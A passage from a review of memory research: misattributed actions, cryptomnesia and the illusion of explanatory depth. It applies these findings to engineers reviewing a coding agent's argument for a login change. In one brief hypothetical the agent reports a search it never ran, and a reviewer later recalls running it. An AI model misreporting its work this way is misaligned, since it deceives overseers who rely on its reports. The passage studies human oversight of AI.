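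Preston and Wegner tried two ways of drawing attention to the misleading cue. In one experiment, some students reported the colour of the type after every anagram, so they had just noted what made some anagrams hard to read. These students no longer claimed more of their partner's solutions when a hard-to-read problem came before an easy-to-read solution. In another experiment, students received a single warning at the start that one colour might make the anagrams feel harder. They claimed fewer solutions overall than unwarned students (5.8% against 10.9%), but misleading effort still increased their claims. A general warning seems to make people more cautious without helping them tell which of their memories are wrong.

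### An artificial partner

Neszmélyi and Pfister tested whether people have a special tendency to claim other people's actions. They told participants that their partner was an artificial agent called SAM, because people in online studies often doubt that a partner is human. This makes their experiments the closest of the action experiments to a person working with a model, although SAM's movements were actually recordings of human mouse movements.

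Participants saw 24 instructions such as "Put the ball in the box!" They dragged eight of the objects into the box themselves, told SAM to move another eight and watched it do so, and only read the instructions for the rest. Each object appeared in two trials, with four repetitions in each. Participants took a surprise test a day later, because people in pilot studies did no better than chance after two weeks.

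In the first experiment, 49 participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had performed each action. They said yes to 62% of SAM's actions and 47% of those they had only read. These rates are much higher than in earlier studies, and Neszmélyi and Pfister suspect that the question itself was part of the reason. Participants rarely claimed new objects, so they weren't saying yes to everything. But someone who remembered an object and was unsure how they had come across it may have been more likely to say yes.

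In the second experiment, 65 other participants could choose between four answers: performed, commanded, read or new. Their answers for the objects they had seen were as follows:

| What happened | Said "performed" | Said "commanded" | Said "read" | Said "new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant performed it | 51.0% | 26.0% | 18.1% | 5.0% |
| SAM performed it on command | 26.2% | 47.5% | 23.9% | 2.5% |
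| Participant only read it | 20.6% | 26.5% | 49.2% | 3.7% |

Participants claimed 26.2% of SAM's actions as their own and attributed 26.0% of their own actions to SAM, a difference well within chance. They confused their own actions with SAM's more often than with instructions they had only read. We would expect both results if people confuse similar sources and have no particular tendency to claim others' work.

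The two experiments also suggest that the wording of a question affects how much people claim as their own work. False claims to SAM's actions fell from 62% to 26% when participants could say how else they had encountered the object. Reviewers may therefore report more checks to an auditor who asks only "Did you check this?" than to one who also offers "I followed the agent's argument" as an answer.

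This study has several limitations. The participants' and SAM's actions were almost identical, and participants identified the source of only about half the old objects correctly. They also gave SAM its commands by clicking the mouse, which may have made its actions feel more like their own. The study had no group who believed SAM was human, so it can't show whether an artificial partner changes the error. Participants who claimed more of SAM's actions weren't the ones who attributed more of their own to SAM, so the equal rates of these two errors might have separate causes.

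### Errors in the other direction

In most other experiments with adults, people credited their own work to others at least as readily as they claimed others' work. In the first experiment by Lange and colleagues, participants who tried to repeat their own actions included 8.33 of their partner's on average, while those who tried to repeat their partner's included 7.65 of their own. These errors made up 22% and 24%, respectively, of everything the two groups recalled. Lange and colleagues also describe a study of verbal problems in which people credited their own ideas to their partner about twice as often as they claimed their partner's. Neszmélyi and Pfister review research in which young children working with a partner claimed more than they gave credit for, but the same studies found no such bias in older people.

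An older study found even clearer evidence that people credit others rather than themselves. Johnson, Raye and two colleagues reported in 1981 that when people falsely recognised a word nobody had presented, they tended to credit it to the other person, which psychologists call the "it had to be you" effect. A likely reason is that people expect to remember their own thoughts, so when a word feels familiar but they don't remember producing it, they conclude that somebody else did. The few mistakes about new objects in Neszmélyi and Pfister's second experiment fit this pattern. Participants took 9.4% of the new objects for old ones, but claimed to have moved only 1.7% themselves.

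The same habit could protect some reviewers. If a claim feels familiar but they don't remember working on it, they would probably attribute it to the model. This protection would be weakest for reviewers who struggled with the argument, because they do remember working on it. If so, reviewers would correctly credit the model with the easy steps and more often claim to have checked the hard ones, though nobody has tested this.

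Even if reviewers are as likely to misremember a check as an argument they only followed, their memories of checking become less reliable the less they check. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier case, who follows 600 arguments and checks 400 answers, later misremembers 26% of each kind as the other. They will remember checking 296 answers that they did check and 156 that they did not, so about a third of the checks they remember never took place. If they had checked only 100 answers and followed 900 arguments, the share would be about three-quarters. The 26% comes from people dragging pictures into a box, and no one knows the rate for reviewers.

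### Forgetting whether an AI or a person wrote something

A reviewer may also confuse what the model wrote with what a colleague wrote. If a colleague wrote in the program's documentation that only one function reads the login table, that is some evidence for step 6 from outside the model's argument. But a reviewer who wrongly remembers the model's claim as coming from the documentation will think they have support that doesn't exist.

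In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) at the University of Mannheim studied whether people notice this distinction when nobody asks them to. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites, three with content written by AI and three by people. After a filler task, they took a surprise test that mixed these statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they said whether it was new and, if not, which website it came from.

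Wrong answers can reveal partial memory. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT but remembers that it came from an AI will guess another AI site, such as Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate such memories from lucky guesses. They estimated a probability of 0.79 that participants could detect whether a statement was old or new. When participants detected an old statement but did not remember its website, the estimated probability that they still remembered whether a human or an AI wrote it was 0.12 for human sites and 0.00 for AI sites.

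The participants remembered the content but almost nothing about where it came from. They hardly remembered the individual websites either, and Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have ignored the sources altogether. People given trivia for an imaginary quiz have little reason to care who wrote it, while a reviewer has good reason to care and usually knows that the argument came from a model. The findings therefore apply more to people who absorb claims from many places over a day than to a reviewer reading a single argument.

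### From shaking a bottle to checking a claim

In the action experiments, the experimenter knows whether a participant shook the bottle, and the participant knows what shaking a bottle is. It is less clear what counts as checking a claim. Someone who only watches the bottle being shaken has not shaken it at all, but a reviewer who reads step 6 has at least thought about whether it is true. The reviewer might later mistake the model's reasoning for their own, which is the kind of mistake these experiments measure. Or they might remember their own reading correctly but wrongly think it amounted to a test. Research on memory for sources doesn't cover this second mistake, because the reviewer remembers the source correctly but misunderstands what a check is.

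Some checks consist of simple actions. A reviewer who tells the agent to search for other functions that read the table, and watches the matches appear, is in much the same position as the participants who commanded SAM, and may later remember running the search themselves. That would do little harm if the matches were real, because the search was an independent check whoever ran it. It would be more serious if the agent had only reported that it searched and found nothing, and the reviewer later remembered running the search.

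Reviewers also have more at stake than participants in the SAM experiments, who could earn a bonus of at most £2 for the memory test. An engineer questioned after a security failure has good reason to think slowly and deliberately about what they remember, and may then realise that they cannot recall any search results. Deliberation helps less if the engineer reasons from what they usually do and concludes that they must have looked.

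Preston and Wegner's results are the most relevant to a reviewer who is still deciding. They conclude that students formed the false sense of authorship while looking at the anagram, because noting the colour of the type at that moment removed the effect of misleading effort. But they did not ask students whose solution it was until at least five minutes later, when it was no longer in front of them.

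## Remembering another's idea as one's own

People who misremember an action can sometimes correct themselves by recalling whose hand they saw, but ideas offer fewer such cues. In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experimental test of cryptomnesia, which is mistaking another person's idea for one's own. Most later studies use some version of their procedure to measure how often it happens.

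### The three-stage test

Brown and Murphy had people work in groups of four. As a blog at SMU, Southern Methodist University in Texas, describes it, the test went as follows:

1. Group members took turns naming examples of a category, such as sports or four-legged animals, until each had given four for every category.
2. Each person wrote down the four examples that they had given themselves.
3. Each person wrote down four new examples that nobody in the group had given.

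Kellogg's *The Psychology of Writing*, as quoted in The Marginalian (2014), reports that 75% of participants included at least one example somebody else had given when recalling their own. When asked for new examples, 70% repeated an earlier one, which was rarely their own.

These percentages count everyone who made at least one mistake in the 16 answers they wrote at each stage, so they make the error look more frequent than it was. In *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, Elliman (2009) puts the rate at 9% of the supposedly new examples. If every answer had a separate 9% chance of being a repeat, 78% of people would make at least one mistake in 16 answers, which is not far from the 70% reported.

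In the recall stage, participants had to write four examples even if they remembered only two. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) points out that some may have filled the gaps with answers they knew were someone else's. When Hollins and colleagues let people leave gaps, the errors still occurred. In one of their experiments, 19 people who had named examples with a partner later sorted everything they could remember into "own answers" and "partner's answers". They listed 9.4% of the partner's answers as their own after a day and 22.1% after a week. They also listed 6.3% of their own answers as the partner's after a day and 17.2% after a week, so this experiment does not clearly show that people favour themselves.

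Marsh and Bower (1993), in *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, replaced the group with a computer. Participants took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in four puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They made substantially more errors than Brown and Murphy's participants. Knowing the partner was a machine evidently did not prevent the error. But the comparison can't show that a machine makes the error more likely, because the task also changed from naming sports to finding words in a puzzle.

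Marsh and Bower explained their results by proposing that people take items they remember strongly for their own and credit weaker ones to their partner. Elliman describes a later test of this idea, in which the participant and the computer solved their shares of the problems 20 minutes apart, with either going first. Participants claimed more of the computer's solutions when they had solved their own share first and their memory of it had had time to fade. A reviewer who thinks about a change in the morning and reads the model's argument in the afternoon is in a similar position.

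### Improving an idea and imagining it

Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, found that how often people claim someone else's idea as their own depends on what they do with the idea, not just on how memorable it is. They added a stage to Brown and Murphy's test. After groups of four had thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, each participant imagined and rated a quarter of the ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, and only heard a third quarter again. The remaining ideas were not repeated. A week later, participants tried to recall the ideas that had been their own.

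Imagining ideas and improving them helped people equally to recall their own ideas, but only improving led them to claim more of other people's. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) reports that improving ideas once can triple the base rate of these errors, and a later study found up to thirteen times as many after people improved the ideas twice.

Such multiples mean little without the rates they start from, and Perfect and Stark's own two experiments, with 27 and 29 students, give both. The first used everyday objects again, and the second asked for ways to improve the students' course, their university's facilities, the city centre and student life. Participants improved some ideas to make themselves more likely to use them, and others to suit a person over 65. The table shows the average number of other members' ideas that each participant later claimed. The percentages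 give these as a share of all the ideas in the same row that participants recalled as their own.

| What the participant did with the idea | Objects: ideas claimed | Objects: share of answers | Student life: ideas claimed | Student life: share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.26 | 15.6% | 0.62 | 26.8% |
| Imagined it | 0.50 | 15.6% | 0.66 | 21.7% |
| Improved it for themselves | 1.37 | 36.6% | 1.59 | 41.5% |
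| Improved it for an older person | 1.35 | 36.2% | 1.59 | 41.1% |

Each row covers 12 ideas from the other three members, so participants in the first experiment claimed about 2% of the ideas they had done nothing with and 11% of those they had improved. The rate rose fivefold, but the corresponding share of answers only slightly more than doubled, because improving ideas had also helped participants recall more of their own. The baseline is also so small, at seven ideas among all 27 students (0.26 per person), that any multiple of it is unstable. Perfect and Stark do not say what rate the thirteenfold increase started from. If it was also 2%, people who improved ideas twice would have claimed a little over a quarter of them.

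The effect also appears when people don't have to recall the ideas. Elliman reports a 2007 study by Stark and Perfect in which participants saw the old ideas and only had to say whose they were. They claimed as their own 8.8% of the other people's ideas they had improved, compared with 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had heard again.

Paying people to avoid the error made little difference. In their second experiment, Stark and colleagues offered participants money for not claiming or repeating other people's ideas. According to Elliman, error rates fell slightly, but 75% of participants still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and nobody met the target for the reward. The errors were therefore probably sincere, and participants could not correct them just by trying harder at the end.

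The conditions that lead people to mistake the source of other memories also affect whether they remember another's idea as their own. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that distraction, similar sources and the setting in which people recall their ideas all had effects. Elliman describes experiments from 1997 in which people repeated more old ideas as new when they had to hurry, and fewer when told to keep careful track of where each one came from. A tired engineer who reviews a dozen similar changes in an afternoon faces several of the conditions that make this mistake more likely.

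### Why improving has this effect

Stark and Perfect explain the result by how people infer where a memory came from. To improve an idea, a person has to come up with something, much as they did for their own ideas. A week later they remember having come up with something and conclude that the whole idea was theirs. Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) reviewed cryptomnesia research in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* and also judged this kind of source-monitoring explanation the most plausible.

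Improving an idea also adds detail and may make it better, so the researchers tested whether either change could explain why people later claim the idea as their own. In one study, participants imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved. They claimed these no more often than ideas that nobody had elaborated. In another study, the researchers told participants that judges had rated their group's ideas, and required three improvements, one or none depending on the rating. The ratings were arbitrary. The number of improvements, not the rating, predicted how often people claimed an idea.

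A third possibility is that people make an idea personal when they improve it. Someone improving the idea of using a brick as a doorstop might picture it at their own front door, painted to match the hall, and later take these details as proof that the idea was theirs. To test this, Perfect and Stark compared improvements participants made for themselves with those they made for an older person. Participants falsely claimed ideas at almost the same rate in both cases.

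Elliman tested whether saying someone else's idea aloud is enough to make people claim it as their own. The 37 participants worked in pairs and read some of their partner's ideas aloud, so that they would remember hearing them in their own voice. They were significantly more likely to claim an idea only if they had improved it.

These results are fairly reassuring about reviewers who only read. Readers do not seem to mistake an argument for their own just because it is detailed and impressive. The results also count against the idea that any mental effort is enough to cause this mistake. Picturing a function rejecting an expired login is more like imagining an idea than improving it, and imagining did not reliably increase false claims of ownership. But participants who imagined an idea only rated how easy it was to picture and how well it would work. Following ten connected steps takes more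 inference, and a reader may have to supply missing links, which is closer to improving an idea.

In most experiments, people credit their own ideas to a partner at least as readily as they claim the partner's. Improving the ideas can also reverse this pattern. Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which pairs worked on health and environmental problems and then improved half the ideas. Participants more often credited their own ideas to their partner when the ideas had been left alone, but more often claimed their partner's when the ideas had been improved.

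The partner in that study was an actor who posed as an expert in one of the two subjects. This had no effect on which ideas participants recalled as their own, but when asked for new ideas, they repeated more of the partner's ideas from that subject. Elliman reports a similar result for ways to reduce traffic accidents. People offered 13% of the ideas as new when they believed town planners had proposed them, and 8% when they believed students had. A reviewer who respects the model may therefore be more likely to repeat one of its objections as a new idea of their own.

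### Ideas and sentences from a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested what people remember about work they did with a modern language model, which none of the studies above involved. The participants were 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week.

In the first session, participants received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or how students can share the work on a group essay. They entered five ideas for each problem, usually in about three words each. For half the problems they worked alone, and for the other half they had to copy ideas from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They then produced a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, writing half of the sentences alone and copying the other half from the chatbot. Every participant therefore had some of their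 own ideas and some AI ideas, each paired with both their own sentences and AI sentences.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory. The table gives Zindulka and colleagues' estimates of how often participants named each source correctly.

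| Idea from | Sentence from | Source of idea correct | Source of sentence correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

Participants did worst with AI ideas that they had put into their own words. They claimed 62.3% of these ideas as their own, compared with 20.7% when the AI had also written the sentence. They also attributed 36.0% of their own ideas to the AI when it had written the sentence, compared with 7.6% when they had written it themselves. On average, writing the sentence made participants 35 percentage points more likely to claim an idea, about the same as the 37-point effect of having supplied the idea.

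This makes "that was my idea" weak evidence when the person also wrote the text. In sentences they wrote themselves, participants claimed 92.4% of their own ideas and 62.3% of the AI's as theirs, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A colleague who initially thought the two sources equally likely should become only 60% confident that the idea was the participant's.

Asking participants how sure they were would not have helped, because they were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the source of AI ideas they had put in their own words was 80.0, only about five points lower than when they had worked entirely alone. At the end, they estimated how many sources they had named correctly. Their estimates were on average 1.12 times their actual score for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences, so someone who had scored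 60% on ideas would typically have guessed about 67%. The scores also included credit for rejecting unseen sentences, so these ratios don't show how badly people misjudged the hardest combination.

Participants also said they remembered 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they had worked on, even though Zindulka and colleagues had put a distinctive name in each one. One sentence proposed planting "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" to collect plastic. Some participants may have thought the chatbot had written the invented brand names.

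### Memory, guesswork and clues in the sentence

Like Metzger and colleagues in the pub-quiz experiment, Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from lucky guesses. The model assumes that a participant first recognises an item or doesn't, then remembers its source or doesn't, and guesses the source if they don't remember it. Among items they recognised, participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they said "AI" for 43% of the ideas and 60% of the sentences, so they leaned towards crediting themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences.

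On these figures, participants should have named the source of an AI idea correctly about 65% of the time, 39% from memory and 26% by luck. They were actually correct 79.3% of the time when the AI had written the sentence and 37.7% of the time when they had written it themselves. The model can't reproduce this difference because it applies the same probabilities to all of a participant's ideas. Tossing a coin would have given 50%, so forgetting alone can't explain the 37.7%, and something must have been misleading participants.

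The most likely cause of these mistakes is the sentences themselves, because in the second session participants saw them without the short ideas behind them. Someone who recognised a sentence as their own writing could reasonably infer that the idea was theirs too, and 58% of participants mentioned using style, such as tone, length or British spelling, to judge where something came from. But if they had always given the idea and the sentence the same source, they would have been right about only a fifth of the mixed items. They did better, so they must have remembered something about the ideas or tended to claim them as their own regardless of who wrote the sentence.

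Writing a sentence about an idea is also similar to improving it, so participants may have come to feel that the AI's ideas were theirs for the reason Stark and Perfect propose. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from an inference based on style. Showing half the participants the original idea without the sentence would help, because they would have no style to judge by.

Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants relied mainly on memory, because they named the source of sentences correctly at least 79% of the time, while people who try to tell AI text from human text usually get only 50% to 55% right. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because recognising one's own writing should be easier than recognising a stranger's. People know their own habits and what they would have thought of.

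The way participants had to use the chatbot also limits the results. When working with AI, they could paste the chatbot's text and delete parts of it but could not type anything, so nobody reworded an AI sentence as people do when they edit a draft. Participants who already had an idea could enter it only by getting the chatbot to write it, and if they later said the idea had been theirs, that answer counted as a mistake. Brainstorming also differs from review because there were no right answers and nobody had to decide whether anything was true.

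### A reviewer who edits or rewrites the argument

A reviewer of the login change might reword step 6, "Only one function reads the table", to name the function, and suggest running the hourly job at twenty past, when the site is quieter. Both changes are improvements, and the research suggests that making them increases the chance that the reviewer will later remember the underlying argument as their own. But the reviewer could make both without discovering the phone app, so step 6 may still be false.

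Suppose the reviewer writes in a report, "No other code reads the logins table, so nobody can use an expired login." The reviewer has put the agent's claim into their own words, and Zindulka and colleagues' participants did worst with this combination. If an auditor shows the reviewer this sentence a week later, the reviewer will probably recognise their own writing and may assume that they also worked out the claim. Managers who ask reviewers to restate an argument in their own words, to make sure they understood it, may therefore also make its source harder to remember.

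A 1988 study by Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann, described by Elliman, is even closer to this case. Participants translated or summarised simple but unfamiliar ideas, and afterwards claimed that they had already known them. The more they felt that their own work had given an idea a new form, the more strongly they claimed this. A reviewer could make the same mistake by believing that they already knew step 6 from years of working on the program, even if they don't remember inventing it. They would then count their own knowledge as separate support for the agent's claim, although that knowledge came from the agent's argument.

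Claiming an idea as one's own is different from claiming to have checked it. Someone who thinks of using a brick as a doorstop needs to do nothing more to call the idea their own, but someone who thinks that only one function reads the table still has to find out whether that is true. To believe they had run a search, the reviewer would have to mistake the claim for their own and then infer that they must have had good grounds for it. Experiments support the first step, but nobody seems to have tested the second. Some reviewers might instead notice that what looks like their own claim has no support, and go back and search.

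Editing an argument can also test it. To name the function in step 6, a careful reviewer might search the program for every place that mentions the table, and would then find the phone app. The participants in these experiments could not test ideas this way, because nothing they could discover while improving a doorstop would have shown that the idea was false. Rewriting an argument may therefore lead to more real checks as well as more imagined ones, but the experiments measured only a risk of imagined checks.

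The effect of working on an argument also depends on what the reviewer has to remember later. In Perfect and Stark's experiment with objects, participants who had to think of new uses repeated an average of 1.23 of the ideas they had done nothing with, but only 0.54 of those they had imagined. Imagining an idea helped them notice that it was old, although the experiment on student life found no such difference. A reviewer who has worked through the agent's argument may therefore be better able to list risks it did not mention, even if they later have trouble remembering who first thought of the risks it did mention.

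## Mistaking a clear explanation for understanding

A reviewer can remember that the agent wrote the argument and still overestimate how much they learned from it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a mistake of this kind, which they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People believe they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain.

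### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil asked people about everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. They wrote out how four of the items worked, as a chain in which each step causes the next.
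4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Many later researchers use a shorter version of this procedure, in which people rate their understanding of several items, explain one and rate it again. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three such experiments with 831 people online. The average rating for the explained item fell by 0.39 points in the first experiment, from 3.99 to 3.60, and by 0.36 and 0.21 in the others. These are small changes on a seven-point scale.

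The drop also depends on the kind of knowledge. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller illusion for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for stories, such as film plots, and none for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, confirms the result for procedures but reports an illusion for familiar film plots. In another of its experiments, the illusion disappeared when common procedures were among the items. The illusion evidently depends on what else people are rating, so these studies cannot provide an estimate of its size among reviewers.

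### Whether a model's argument is like a procedure

The ten-step argument for the login change resembles a procedure because its steps are numbered and read in order, but the reader doesn't carry them out. Reading why a change is safe gives the reader neither the practice that comes from cooking pasta nor a result as easy to check as whether the pasta is done.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the illusion, and all four could affect the reviewer. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed, and the reviewer has the whole argument on the screen. They think they know how a system works when they can name its parts, and the reviewer can name the table, the hourly job and the function after reading the argument. They find it hard to tell when their understanding of a complex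 system is complete. They also get little practice at explaining such systems, though this may be less true of senior engineers.

Steps 6 to 8 explain how the program rejects an expired login, so they resemble the mechanisms for which the illusion is strongest. The illusion may be weaker for a worked calculation, which is more like a procedure because the reader could repeat each operation. No known experiment has compared the two kinds of argument.

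The procedure compares how well people think they can explain something with how well they find they can when they try. It doesn't test whether the explanation is true. A reviewer who could write out all ten steps and every link between them from memory would show no illusion, even though step 6 is false.

### Why the ratings fall

The usual account is that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in what they know about zippers. If that were the only effect, their ratings of how well they understand helicopters should stay the same. To test this, Meyers and colleagues had participants rate their understanding of six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how many points the average ratings fell.

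| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2: the same six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural events and economic questions | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things at least as much as their ratings for the thing they explained. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that it lowered them more, because the pattern varied from item to item. People who explained nothing also lowered their ratings, so part of the drop seems to come from rating the same thing twice. In the third experiment, ratings for the explained item fell only 0.06 points further than ratings in the comparison group. However, earlier researchers had usually found no drop in their comparison groups, so it is unclear how much of the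 original effect comes from repeated rating.

In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson objects that participants re-rated all six items on one page, which may have encouraged them to compare the items. But Wilson's own experiment, in which people explained six devices and rated twelve, had a similar result, and ratings fell even further for the devices they had not explained.

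A lower rating is therefore poor evidence that someone has found a gap in their knowledge of that particular item, because failing to explain something also seems to make people less sure of what they know in general. The Waterloo thesis proposes that both effects occur. In its analysis, people lowered their ratings more when their explanation fell further short of what they had first claimed, but only for the item they had explained. So they also seem to learn something specific about that item.

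A general loss of confidence would make a reviewer doubt steps 6 and 7 equally, although only step 6 is false. To know where to look, they would need to notice that they cannot say how anyone established that only one function reads the table.

People may also misunderstand the first question. When asked how well they understand a zipper, they may think of what it does and how to use it, and only learn later that the experimenter was asking about the mechanism. Everyday language encourages this misunderstanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

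Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this explanation with 83 students, who rated a list of objects and then explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students rated how well they understood the objects in general, as in the original study, and others rated how well they understood the objects' physical workings. Asking about physical workings eliminated the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zipper.

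The experiments by Meyers and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the answer. From the second experiment on, they told participants at the start that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next. First ratings for the six devices were about 3.5, compared with 4.0 in the first experiment, as we would expect if people had an easier standard in mind before. But the ratings still fell nearly as much after the explanation.

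Wilson raises another possibility, *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people repeat a measurement. Regression would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it can't by itself explain why the average falls.

A reviewer could easily make the mistake Silk-Eglit and Kurtz describe. After reading the agent's argument, the reviewer knows what the change is meant to do. They may mistake this for knowing how the program keeps out visitors with expired logins, which would include knowing every place where the program decides who is logged in.

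### Knowledge that someone else has

People can also feel that they understand something because they know where to find the answer. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had participants search the internet for explanations and then rate how well they could answer questions unrelated to what they had looked up. Across nine experiments, searching raised people's estimates of their own knowledge. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the time people spent and the content they saw.

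Participants might have been counting the internet as part of what they knew. To test this, Fisher and colleagues asked them to predict how active their brains would be while they answered, with more activity corresponding to better explanations. Those who had searched the internet still expected more activity, which suggests they were not counting it as part of their knowledge. General overconfidence did not explain the results either. The effect occurred even when people found nothing, so the act of searching seems to matter more than the answers.

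*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. Comparing two groups avoids the problem that people tend to give lower ratings when they rate themselves again.

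The result suggests that real checks may have an unwelcome side effect. Suppose the reviewer looks up the function in step 7 and sees the comparison with the clock. If searching a program works like searching the internet, which nobody seems to have tested, the reviewer may then feel that they know the whole login system better, including the parts they never opened.

People may also feel that they understand something because they know that others do. Wilson describes a 2016 study in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to obtain.

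Sloman and Rabb explain this with the *community-of-knowledge hypothesis*, which holds that people don't clearly separate what they know from what others know. For example, Wilson notes that almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why. This confusion is usually harmless, because the people who can explain are there to ask. It is more dangerous in review, where the reviewer has to find out whether the party who seems to understand is wrong. A coding agent has often read far more of the program than its reviewer, and it will answer questions at any time. Just knowing that may make the reviewer feel better informed.

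### The same text, with and without a chatbot

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether getting an explanation from a chatbot strengthens the illusion. They gave 102 university students four questions such as "How do zippers work?" and had ChatGPT write a detailed explanation for each in advance. They then assigned the students at random to three groups:

- One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared texts.
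- Another group read the same texts on a screen, without knowing where they came from.
- The last group received no texts.

The students predicted how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and then rated it. Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among students who read the texts directly and 0.90 points more than among those who received nothing. The 0.54 figure is imprecise because each group had about 34 students. Its standard error is 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about one point.

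The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* also examines the students' explanations. Coders judged their quality, and the researchers measured their length, variety of words and similarity in meaning. The chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations than the group that read the same texts directly. This rules out the most charitable interpretation of the result, that talking to the chatbot taught students more and made them harsher judges of their own writing.

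A larger fall can also occur when two groups predict equally good explanations and one then writes worse ones, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot made students more confident. Perhaps the chatbot group read less carefully. In either case, students in that group were worse at predicting what they could do, but the remedy would differ. They needed a more realistic idea of what they knew if they were overconfident, but needed to reread the text if they had read it carelessly.

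The chatbot group also differed from the readers in more than one way. They asked for the texts, and they knew ChatGPT had supplied them. If asking made the difference, they may have felt they had done part of the work, much as people do when they search the internet. If knowing the source made the difference, they may have relied on ChatGPT's knowledge as Sloman and Rabb's participants relied on the scientists'. A reviewer who asks an agent to justify its change has also requested the text and knows its source, so the result is relevant whichever explanation is right.

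A comparison with web search also suggests that people learn less from a chatbot's summaries. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes an experiment in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT, and then gave their advice. In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, one of the researchers concludes that relying on AI summaries alone is less helpful for people who want deep knowledge. Searching may therefore teach people more than a chatbot does, even though it also makes them overestimate what they know.

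A text can make people feel they understand something it hardly explains. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 students to rate how well they understood how ChatGPT works. Then 80 of them wrote an explanation, while the other 90 read a university's warning about using its text in assignments, which covered fraud, unreliable sources and the risk of being caught. When the students rated their understanding again, ratings fell among those who had tried to explain but rose among those who had read the warning. Elsayed and Verheyen had not expected the rise. Rating twice is unlikely to explain it, since doing so tended to lower ratings in the other studies.

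### Explanations of a model's predictions

Before chatbots became common, Chromik and colleagues studied a related problem in *explainable AI*, techniques that show people why a model made a prediction. Their participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about a borrower raised or lowered this estimate. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took seven percentage points off the average risk of 32%.

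A supervisor guided 40 participants through the tasks by video call, and another 107 worked alone online. Both groups rated their understanding of the model after each task. The online group also rated it before seeing any explanations.

| Rated after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | no rating | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
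| Predicting what the model would say | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

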